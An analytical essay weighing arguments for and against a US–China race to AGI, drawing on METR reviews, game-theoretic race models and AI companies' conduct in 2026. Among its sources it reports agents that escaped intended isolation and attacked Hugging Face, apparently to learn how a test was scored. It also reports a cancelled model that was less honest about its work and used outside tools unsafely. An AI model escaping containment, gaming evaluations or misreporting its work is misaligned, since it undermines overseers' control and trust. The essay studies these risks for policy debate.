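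The speed of self-improvement depends on how much longer or shorter each round is than the last. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, and each later round brings an equal gain but takes *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* is less than 1, the total time for any number of rounds never exceeds 12/(1 − *k*) months, which is two years when *k* is 0.5 and ten years when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is more than 1, every round is slower than the last and there is no explosion, even though the system is doing all the research itself. Whether *k* is below 1 depends on whether each generation speeds up research enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next gain, and no definition of AGI can settle that.

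Anthropic's models improved unusually fast in early 2026, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that a feedback loop had begun. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or it might have trained a much larger model, which would bring forward gains that it could not repeat.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much better access. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which rules out one of Todd's alternatives. METR tentatively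 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team weighed it. A doubling with people still directing the research is far from a terrifying rate, and it doesn't show whether *k* is above or below 1, because that depends on whether the next doubling comes sooner or later than this one did.

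Still, measurements now support a step that Tegmark defended in 2024 with a definition. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, another METR team warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

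The first step is therefore reasonable if "by definition" is replaced with "quite possibly, and perhaps soon". Slow self-improvement would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but it would not make an AGI safe, and a race would use up that extra time.

### Whether unsolved control means losing control

Tegmark described two traditional approaches to the problem. One is to control something much smarter than people, for instance through formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. The other is to make control unnecessary by giving the system goals that match humanity's interests and ensuring it keeps them through every round of self-improvement. He thought neither was likely to work in time. Most of what companies called alignment trained models not to *say* bad things, which he compared to training a committed Nazi never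 to reveal his views. He added that the first AGI would probably combine a language model with memory, code and other tools, and that research on aligning such hybrids had barely started.

He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that any company claiming to have a secret one was lying, because a company that lost the race would much rather have its competitor's AGI be aligned than have unaligned machines take over the world.

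That is a clever argument for publishing safety research, but it doesn't show that a secretive company is lying. The methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product, so a company may hide them for commercial reasons. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the information could accelerate other developers.

Several readers took up the challenge. One, writing as Noosphere89, proposed building large synthetic datasets that illustrate human values and training the system on them before it can deceive its evaluators. Another suggested requiring an agent to check the likely results of any major action against its instructions and a written set of ethical rules. This reader would start with a system that only follows instructions and use it to help align its successors. Tegmark answered Noosphere89 that the plan contained no theorems, proofs or numerical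 bounds on risk. By his figures, regulators require a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and a reactor less than a 0.0001% chance of melting down per year. He thought it would be crazy to hold AGI to a lower standard.

The readers conceded that their plans did not demonstrate safety, but they pointed out that no industry has ever proved its products safe. Engineers rely on calculations, tests and several layers of imperfect protection. A proof also covers only what someone can specify, and nobody can specify everything that an AGI might do to the world. Tegmark gives a good reason not to release an AGI based on these plans, but he does not show that the plans would fail.

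Tegmark makes the same leap in the statement, beginning by saying that experts have no way to control such a system and ending by calling it "inherently uncontrollable". People had no way to control a powered aircraft in 1900 but found one within a few years. To conclude from an unsolved problem that disaster is nearly certain, he needs evidence that the problem will stay unsolved until it is too late.

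The best reason to think developers might lose control of AGI is that the risk is so hard to measure. In September 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and thought even that was generous. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. There is no settled way to find out whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

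Anthropic has tried to do so for its own models. Its *Risk Report* (Anthropic, August 2026) argues that the risk is low through a chain of claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting harmfully while evading detection. The company acknowledges that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. One reader's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), notes that the company had also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

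METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

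The reviewers' findings are reassuring about 2026 but weigh against racing. Today's models seem fairly safe mostly because they lack certain capabilities, and an AGI race aims to build models that have them. But the reviewers did not find that Anthropic's models were secretly hostile, or that better safeguards were out of reach. Their findings support the claim that nobody knows how to control AGI much better than the claim that whoever builds it will lose control.

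One reply to the essay described people who would accept all this and still race. They expect to build AGI in a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it is, and release it only once they can control it. Telling them that AGI is dangerous makes them race harder, because they want to study it before an enemy has it. They would change their minds only if they thought the AGI would escape the laboratory.

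*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents communicated during a security test even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Since systems well short of AGI got around a leading company's isolation, the sealed laboratory looks much less safe. But their escape was temporary, so the incident is better evidence that serious accidents will happen on the way to AGI than that people will permanently lose control.

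People who disagreed before the summer still draw different conclusions from it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) treat the year's events as steps towards human extinction. Cotra reports a more moderate shift. She says a number of researchers and industry leaders, including Amodei, now think the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing down. Amodei's plan for "scaling quickly" had provoked Tegmark's essay.

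### What changes if the risk is 10 percent

In his statement, Tegmark calls the loss of control "almost inevitable". Many people who work on the problem and worry about it give much lower odds. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the current danger was low but that there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone in future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

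An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an American official gives the following scores to four possible outcomes:

- 100 if the United States is first to build an AGI that it can control.
- 70 if nobody builds AGI.
- 50 if China is first to build an AGI that it can control.
- 0 if whoever builds AGI loses control of it.

The official gives the United States a 60% chance of winning a race. If nothing went wrong, a race would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Multiplying by the chance of keeping control gives the expected scores below.

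| Chance that the builder loses control | Both countries race | Neither builds AGI | Only China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 70 | 45 |
| 50% | 40 | 70 | 25 |
| 90% | 8 | 70 | 5 |

At a 90% risk, Tegmark's description is right. A race is worth almost nothing to this official, and an agreement that nobody builds AGI is worth nearly nine times as much. At 10%, the race is worth slightly more than the agreement. The two are equal at 12.5%. Below that, step 4 no longer holds as Tegmark stated it, because the side that builds AGI first usually does win, and step 5 therefore fails too.

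The last column corresponds to a reader's game-theoretic objection. If China will definitely race whatever the United States does, racing scores higher than staying out at every level of risk in the table, including 90%. The reader said the answer depends on how likely a takeover is, how bad it would be if China got a controllable AGI first, and how likely China is to hold back if America does. Tegmark had written that he had yet to hear a "but China!" argument that made sense if the race really was suicidal. The reader's argument does make sense if the risk is below 100% and a second racer does not add to it. But if American participation raised the risk from 10% to more than about 44%, the official would do better to stay out and let China race alone.

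The result also depends on the scores. Tegmark argues that, for now, AGI would add little to what controllable AI tools can deliver. An official who believed that might give a world without AGI a score of 85, and would then prefer an agreement to a race even with no risk of losing control. Someone who thought human extinction incomparably worse than Chinese dominance would also prefer an agreement at a much lower risk of losing control. If losing control killed everyone, a 10% risk would amount to more than 800 million expected deaths, nearly all of them outside the country that took the risk.

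Other people fear something else more. Noosphere89 guessed that Amodei thought permanent authoritarian rule considerably more likely than an AI catastrophe, and suggested that this was the real disagreement. Another reader replied with a formula:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(authoritarianism, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Suppose two people both think a controllable AGI would have a 60% chance of leading to permanent dictatorship. One is 90% sure that people will keep control, so they put the overall chance of dictatorship at 54%. The other thinks control is only 10% likely, so they put it at 6%. Their estimates differ because they disagree about engineering, not politics. Tegmark argued that building AGI without a convincing way to control it would be crazy even for someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction. That is true if such a person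 expects control to fail, but much less obvious if they think it will probably succeed.

An opponent of racing has to argue differently if the risk is 10%, though a risk of that size does not make racing sensible. Russian roulette with one bullet carries a risk of about 17%. Most people would object strongly to a government playing it with everyone's lives, but they would not call it a game that nobody survives. During the Cold War, governments accepted some risk of nuclear war so as not to lose to a rival, and an official who believed the 10% figure might see an AGI race similarly. To persuade that official, FLI would need to show that an agreement is possible or that racing itself makes the risk much larger.

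### The charge of fraud and the claim of consensus

The statement contains several claims about the Commission and about expert opinion, and they vary in quality.

Tegmark accuses the Commission of "committing scientific fraud by suggesting AGI is almost certainly controllable". Scientific fraud means fabricating or falsifying evidence, and the commissioners presented no evidence about control. Negligence would have been a fair charge, because they assumed that the United States could "acquire" AGI and benefit from it, and leaving out the main danger of a project is a serious failing in advice to Congress. Tegmark's complaint that the report seemed to have had little input from AI experts is better founded, given its technical mistakes.

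He also writes that the world's leading experts agree that there is no way to predict or control such a system and no reliable way to align it. This is a fair summary if it means that nobody has yet demonstrated a dependable method, and Cotra's account suggests that this was still true two years later. But he is wrong if he means that experts expect to lose control. In the large 2023 survey of AI experts, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is alarming for any technology, but around half of the respondents put the risk below 10%.

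Tegmark quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as saying that once AI is smarter than people it "will take control". The following month Hinton told the BBC that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years was 10% to 20%. The two remarks are compatible, since an AI could take control without killing anyone. But readers of the statement would be unlikely to realize that Hinton, the most eminent person it quotes, thought humanity would probably survive.

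The statement's other evidence of agreement is the one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. According to Tegmark, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined leading researchers in warning that AGI could cause human extinction. All three did sign the declaration, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention AGI, give a probability, or address whether anyone could control such a system. "Could cause extinction" is a reasonable paraphrase, but a call to reduce a risk implies that the signatories thought they could reduce it. All three executives went on trying to build AGI, so the declaration can't show that they considered the attempt suicidal.

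This affects how far a reader should trust FLI's description of the field, but it does not refute the argument, which holds or fails regardless of how many people accept it. In the essay, Tegmark acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how close AGI was, and he discussed people who reject his conclusion. Five weeks later, writing for a political audience, he left most of that out.

### Later versions of the argument

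FLI has since revised the argument, making it easier to defend. *Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, argued that the danger lies in AI that combines high intelligence, broad generality and the autonomy to act without supervision. This answered a complaint from several of Tegmark's readers. He had advised building only safe AI, which he defined as AI that people can control, so his advice was close to telling people to build AI safely. A regulator can look for Aguirre's three properties before anyone knows whether a system is controllable.

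Tegmark had mostly argued that control was an unsolved problem, but Aguirre also gave a reason why it might be impossible. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he said that true superintelligence would exceed people by so much in speed, complexity and depth that controlling it would be "like a fern controlling General Motors". Ferns did not design General Motors or choose its goals, however, whereas people will train the first very capable systems and may be able to shape their goals before the gap becomes so wide. Aguirre's analogy is more convincing about systems far beyond human level than about the first AGI, so his case against a race to AGI depends heavily on step 1, how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

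The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was a bigger change. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a radio interview with Tegmark, followed its release. The statement asks for a conditional ban, so signatories only had to think that developers should demonstrate safety before they proceed. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 10% can agree with that as easily as someone who puts it at 90%. The subject had also moved from AGI to superintelligence, where the argument that humans would lose control is stronger. But a ban on superintelligence alone would leave countries free to run the race to AGI that the Commission had proposed.

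Tegmark became less patient with people who hoped to win the race responsibly. In a later post on the forum LessWrong, he divided the AI safety community into two camps, one of which wanted to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members, he wrote, typically argued that superintelligence was inevitable, so their own group had better build it. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded with dismay that most of the effective altruism movement belonged to that camp, and anticipated the reply that nobody could be certain of extinction.

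By September 2026, FLI was campaigning on the first step of the argument. After a group of heads of state called for control over the most advanced models, the institute's director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded that "we must pressure AI companies" to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement.

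## Whether competition makes developers less careful

Tegmark overstates his third step, that a race leaves no time to learn how to control AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely and still pay people to work on safety. But the case against racing requires only that each competitor takes fewer precautions than it would if nobody were close behind. Several groups of researchers have modeled this, and there is now some evidence from experiments and from AI companies' behavior.

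### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, the AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

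Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The American official in the earlier example, who valued a controllable Chinese AGI half as much as an American one, has an enmity of 0.5.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can do one of two things:

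- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the laggard, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- **Undercut the leader.** The laggard gets the higher score if its safety level is just below *s* − *d*. Its own AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, and success is worth 1, so this option is worth about *s* − *d*.

Undercutting pays when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being undercut, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* exceeds 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

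With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the laggard would undercut the leader and win.

| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
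|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Opponents of racing can point to the first two rows, where the technology is the same and greater enmity alone raises the risk from 40% to 70%. The third row supports people who want America to stay ahead, because a longer lead reduces the risk to zero. That is a respectable argument for export controls on chips, and perhaps for a crash programme. But a programme that doubled both the lead and the enmity would bring the risk back to 40%, as the fourth row shows.

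Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but with two teams, only the laggard's enmity affects the risk, because the leader prefers to win however it feels about its rival. So while the United States leads, the danger depends on how much Chinese leaders would mind an American victory. Hostile talk in Washington raises the risk to the extent that Chinese leaders believe it.

The model assumes that any team can achieve complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. This assumption favors supporters of racing. If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control AGI, even a very long lead may not be enough to make it safe.

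### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams whose capabilities fall at random within a range:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
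|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, and lowering that level slightly raises its chance of winning only a little. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a much stronger reason to cut corners. Risk is lower when capability varies more, because skill then matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk rises from 50% when two teams compete without knowing any capabilities to 80% when five do.

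Washington and Beijing still have reason to watch each other, because governments can guess badly about a rival, whereas the ignorant teams in the model know the odds and are right on average. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Kuiken's advice to assume that China might surprise America at any time comes close to recommending an overestimate.

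They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. If so, officials who believe the first AGI will decide the whole contest have the strongest incentive to be careless in building it.

### Later models

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a longer lead can increase the danger, which never happens in the two-team model. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they either wait or deploy a version of it. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk.

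A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, prefers to wait, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, since that is its only chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner close enough to win by cutting a corner but not by running. If they are right, the worst policy would be to keep China slightly behind while convincing its leaders that losing would be intolerable. Export controls could have that effect, though they could also push China far enough back that it stopped trying. An official couldn't use the model to predict which of these would happen.

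Their other unexpected result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard becomes more cautious, and above about 20% the leader does too. A discovery that lowered the risk of each attempt from just above 17% to just below it would therefore raise the overall risk. Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements always help, and that point comes sooner between bitter enemies. Greater enmity never made the race safer, whatever values they gave the other variables.

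*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more companies, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This supports merging American developers into one project, which could also have a larger budget. However, in the model, more money per company always brings AGI sooner, and whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the size of the market. The Commission's plan would have increased funding without merging the developers.

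These models all assume a trade-off between speed and safety, which some supporters of racing dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the supporters' argument fairly. Results from weak AI systems may not apply to strong ones, so alignment researchers need powerful systems to study. They may also need such systems to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research.

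This is a good objection to stopping early but a weaker defence of racing. Researchers who need a powerful model also need time to study it before their colleagues train a more powerful one, and a company with a rival close behind may not give them that time.

### An experiment and some simulation games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

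The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. However, their rival's last move did predict them. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

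That pattern came from exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The evidence for the paper's title is shakier. Players who were ahead seemed less inclined to play Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also took account of first-round choices. The bigger problem is that every player had a rival. Without a group playing alone, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful, only that people in a competition tend to copy each other's recklessness. (The Future of Life Institute funded Han's work on this subject.)

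Simulation games are richer and harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they choose up to two policy actions and divide their research budget without knowing what the others have chosen. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The facilitators became convinced that races are destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depends on international cooperation. Players kept making international agreements, but these were often fragile, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

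The designers built the game to resemble a race and to teach people about catastrophic risk, so it isn't surprising that the players raced and the facilitators worried. The paper is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it will.

### How AI companies have behaved

The best evidence against the premise that competition makes developers less careful is OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, according to the journalist Deepa Seetharaman. In August it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

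In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it would not have done if it cared only about speed. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at asking permission before continuing, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

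Still, these delays did little commercial harm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the Axios story. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said the company had strengthened its protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative and claiming to have overtaken Anthropic. By November Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so cancelling GPT-6.1 had set OpenAI back only weeks. The cancelled model would also have irritated customers, who don't want an assistant that misleads them about its work. Even so, Zeff called the decision a rare case.

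A harder test is whether companies keep promises that are expensive and matter little to customers. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a "Superalignment" team, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never delivered the computing power, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. This is a clear case of a company giving safety work low priority, but OpenAI did not cite competition as the reason.

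In other cases, companies have openly cited competition as a reason to loosen their safety commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors were pressing ahead.

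A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has a reason to blame its competitors, so these explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. The OpenAI clause is better evidence because the company wrote it before it needed an excuse. It also matches the experiment, in which players became less careful after their rivals did. A developer whose rivals say they will become less careful if others do has less reason to expect them to match its caution.

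Competition has made companies in other industries less careful too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites reporting on Microsoft and Google choosing "speed over caution" alongside sources on the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 Max. Stafford and colleagues add Facebook, which they say knowingly promoted content that made people angry in order to protect its falling market share.

The record fits the weaker claim that competition makes companies reluctant to promise precautions that could make them lose their competitive position. Companies have still taken precautions, including some that delayed a flagship product.

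### From companies to states

Companies are an imperfect guide to how governments would behave. OpenAI's staff presumably don't think a safe AGI built by Anthropic would be half as bad as a catastrophe, but many officials in Washington might think that about a Chinese one. By the formula above, that higher enmity means less safety for the same lead. Companies also have customers who complain and courts that can fine them, while a secret state programme would have neither. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, while a government is responsible for everyone a disaster would hurt. A government can also make all its companies slow down at once.

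States have traded safety for advantage with nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues write that President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by accident, but he wanted his forces to be able to respond even if they lost contact with him. He kept the decision secret, so he can't have meant it to deter the Soviets.

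The first atomic test is a more ambiguous example. In 1942 Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be wrong, but some worry remained until the test. Germany had surrendered by then, so fear of a German bomb can explain why the bomb was nearly ready, but not why the physicists went ahead with the test.

The American government has cited the AI race as a reason to remove rules. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this reasoning to an older international relations theory that a much stronger state is safer because nobody dares to fight it. On that view, safety checks that slow a country down leave it exposed to its rivals. But the theory was about threats from rivals, and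 a stronger AI does not protect its owner from an accident with that AI. The administration's de facto approval of new models, which Hashim and colleagues describe, suggests that it has since accepted some of this argument.

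## What the winner would gain and how the rival would respond

In the models of careless racing, winning is valuable by assumption. For supporters of a race to AGI, the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describe as enough for "complete world domination". If the first AGI brought such a lead, the country about to come second would have a strong reason to stop the leader, by force if necessary. A much smaller advantage would make both racing and attacking harder to justify.

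### What a decisive advantage would take

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while sacrificing almost nothing. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) If the United States could defeat China but would lose Los Angeles in the process, it would have a decisive advantage, but the president would probably never use it.

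In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. It has to come suddenly, because rivals can match a gradual improvement, or see where it is heading and intervene. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state can dominate a country that can still destroy its cities. They discuss superintelligence because the case for such an advantage is clearest there. They think a state might gain more from spreading AGI through the economy than from building it first. That weakens the case for the Commission's project, whose goal was to acquire AGI.

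A country also has to turn its AI into power. It still has to build the drones, run the factories and keep its allies, and it may do these things badly or spend too much on them. *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addresses this step with a framework of mechanisms by which either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. CNAS (2026) considers this question neglected compared with whether AGI is coming. The first country to build AGI could lose power if it frightened its neighbours into an opposing alliance, or put so many of its own people out of work that its politics became unstable. A rival that copied the technology a year later might make better use of it.

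### Whether a lead would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. If capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little hope of dominating one at level 29. If so, reaching a level first gives a state little advantage unless its lead then grows.

An intelligence explosion could increase the leader's advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* is more sceptical. It argues that a lead large enough for hegemony would need a breakthrough that the leader could defend, and that even many optimistic researchers have come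 to doubt a sudden takeoff. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed gives some reason to question that doubt, but a doubling makes a six-month lead worth only one year of ordinary progress. A faster explosion also makes it more likely that people lose control of the result, in which case no state has the advantage.

A rival can also catch up by stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only level 5 would keep out the most determined state hackers. In 2025 AI companies were generally at level 2 or 3, and a few months of hurried work would not have taken them to level 5. Delaney points out, though, that China might lack the computing power to compete even with identical models.

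Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. Delaney considers a more exotic scheme, in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive it. That would be more than enough to deter an attack, since North Korea's small arsenal still deters an invasion even though the country is decades behind the United States in most technologies.

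Rendall and colleagues warn that people speculating about whether nuclear deterrence would survive a superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a reason not to be sure that deterrence would survive, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail.

AGI by itself therefore probably wouldn't let one nuclear power dominate another. A long lead in superintelligence might, though nobody knows how long it would have to be. The winner would more likely gain superiority in everything short of nuclear war, such as cyberattacks, intelligence gathering and industrial production. That advantage would be very valuable, but a rival could tolerate it.

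But governments will act on what they expect, even if their expectations are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which Americans had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

### The Manhattan Trap

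Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises and try to show that those premises count against racing. They assume that the first superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They don't argue for these assumptions, because someone who rejects them has little reason to race. From these assumptions, they derive three dangers.

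The race could lead to war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, an American project to build it would threaten China's survival even before it was finished, and China would have to act early or not at all. Starting an all-out war would be suicidal, but Chinese leaders might hope that a cyberattack or a missile strike on data centres would not escalate that far. Americans have given them reason to worry. Amodei, for example, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

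They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and think each of them fails:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then there is no rival to race against.
- America might keep the project secret. But its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would give it away, and the original Manhattan Project leaked too.
- China might expect to win. But that requires a race so close that neither side has any time to spare for safety.

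America gains no lead if Chinese spies can steal its AGI research, but security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack.

If AGI would give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army in the world could defeat the army of the state that built it. Capability would have to rise extremely fast for one state to get so far ahead before the others react, and control methods that worked on one system may not work on a much stronger one a few weeks later.

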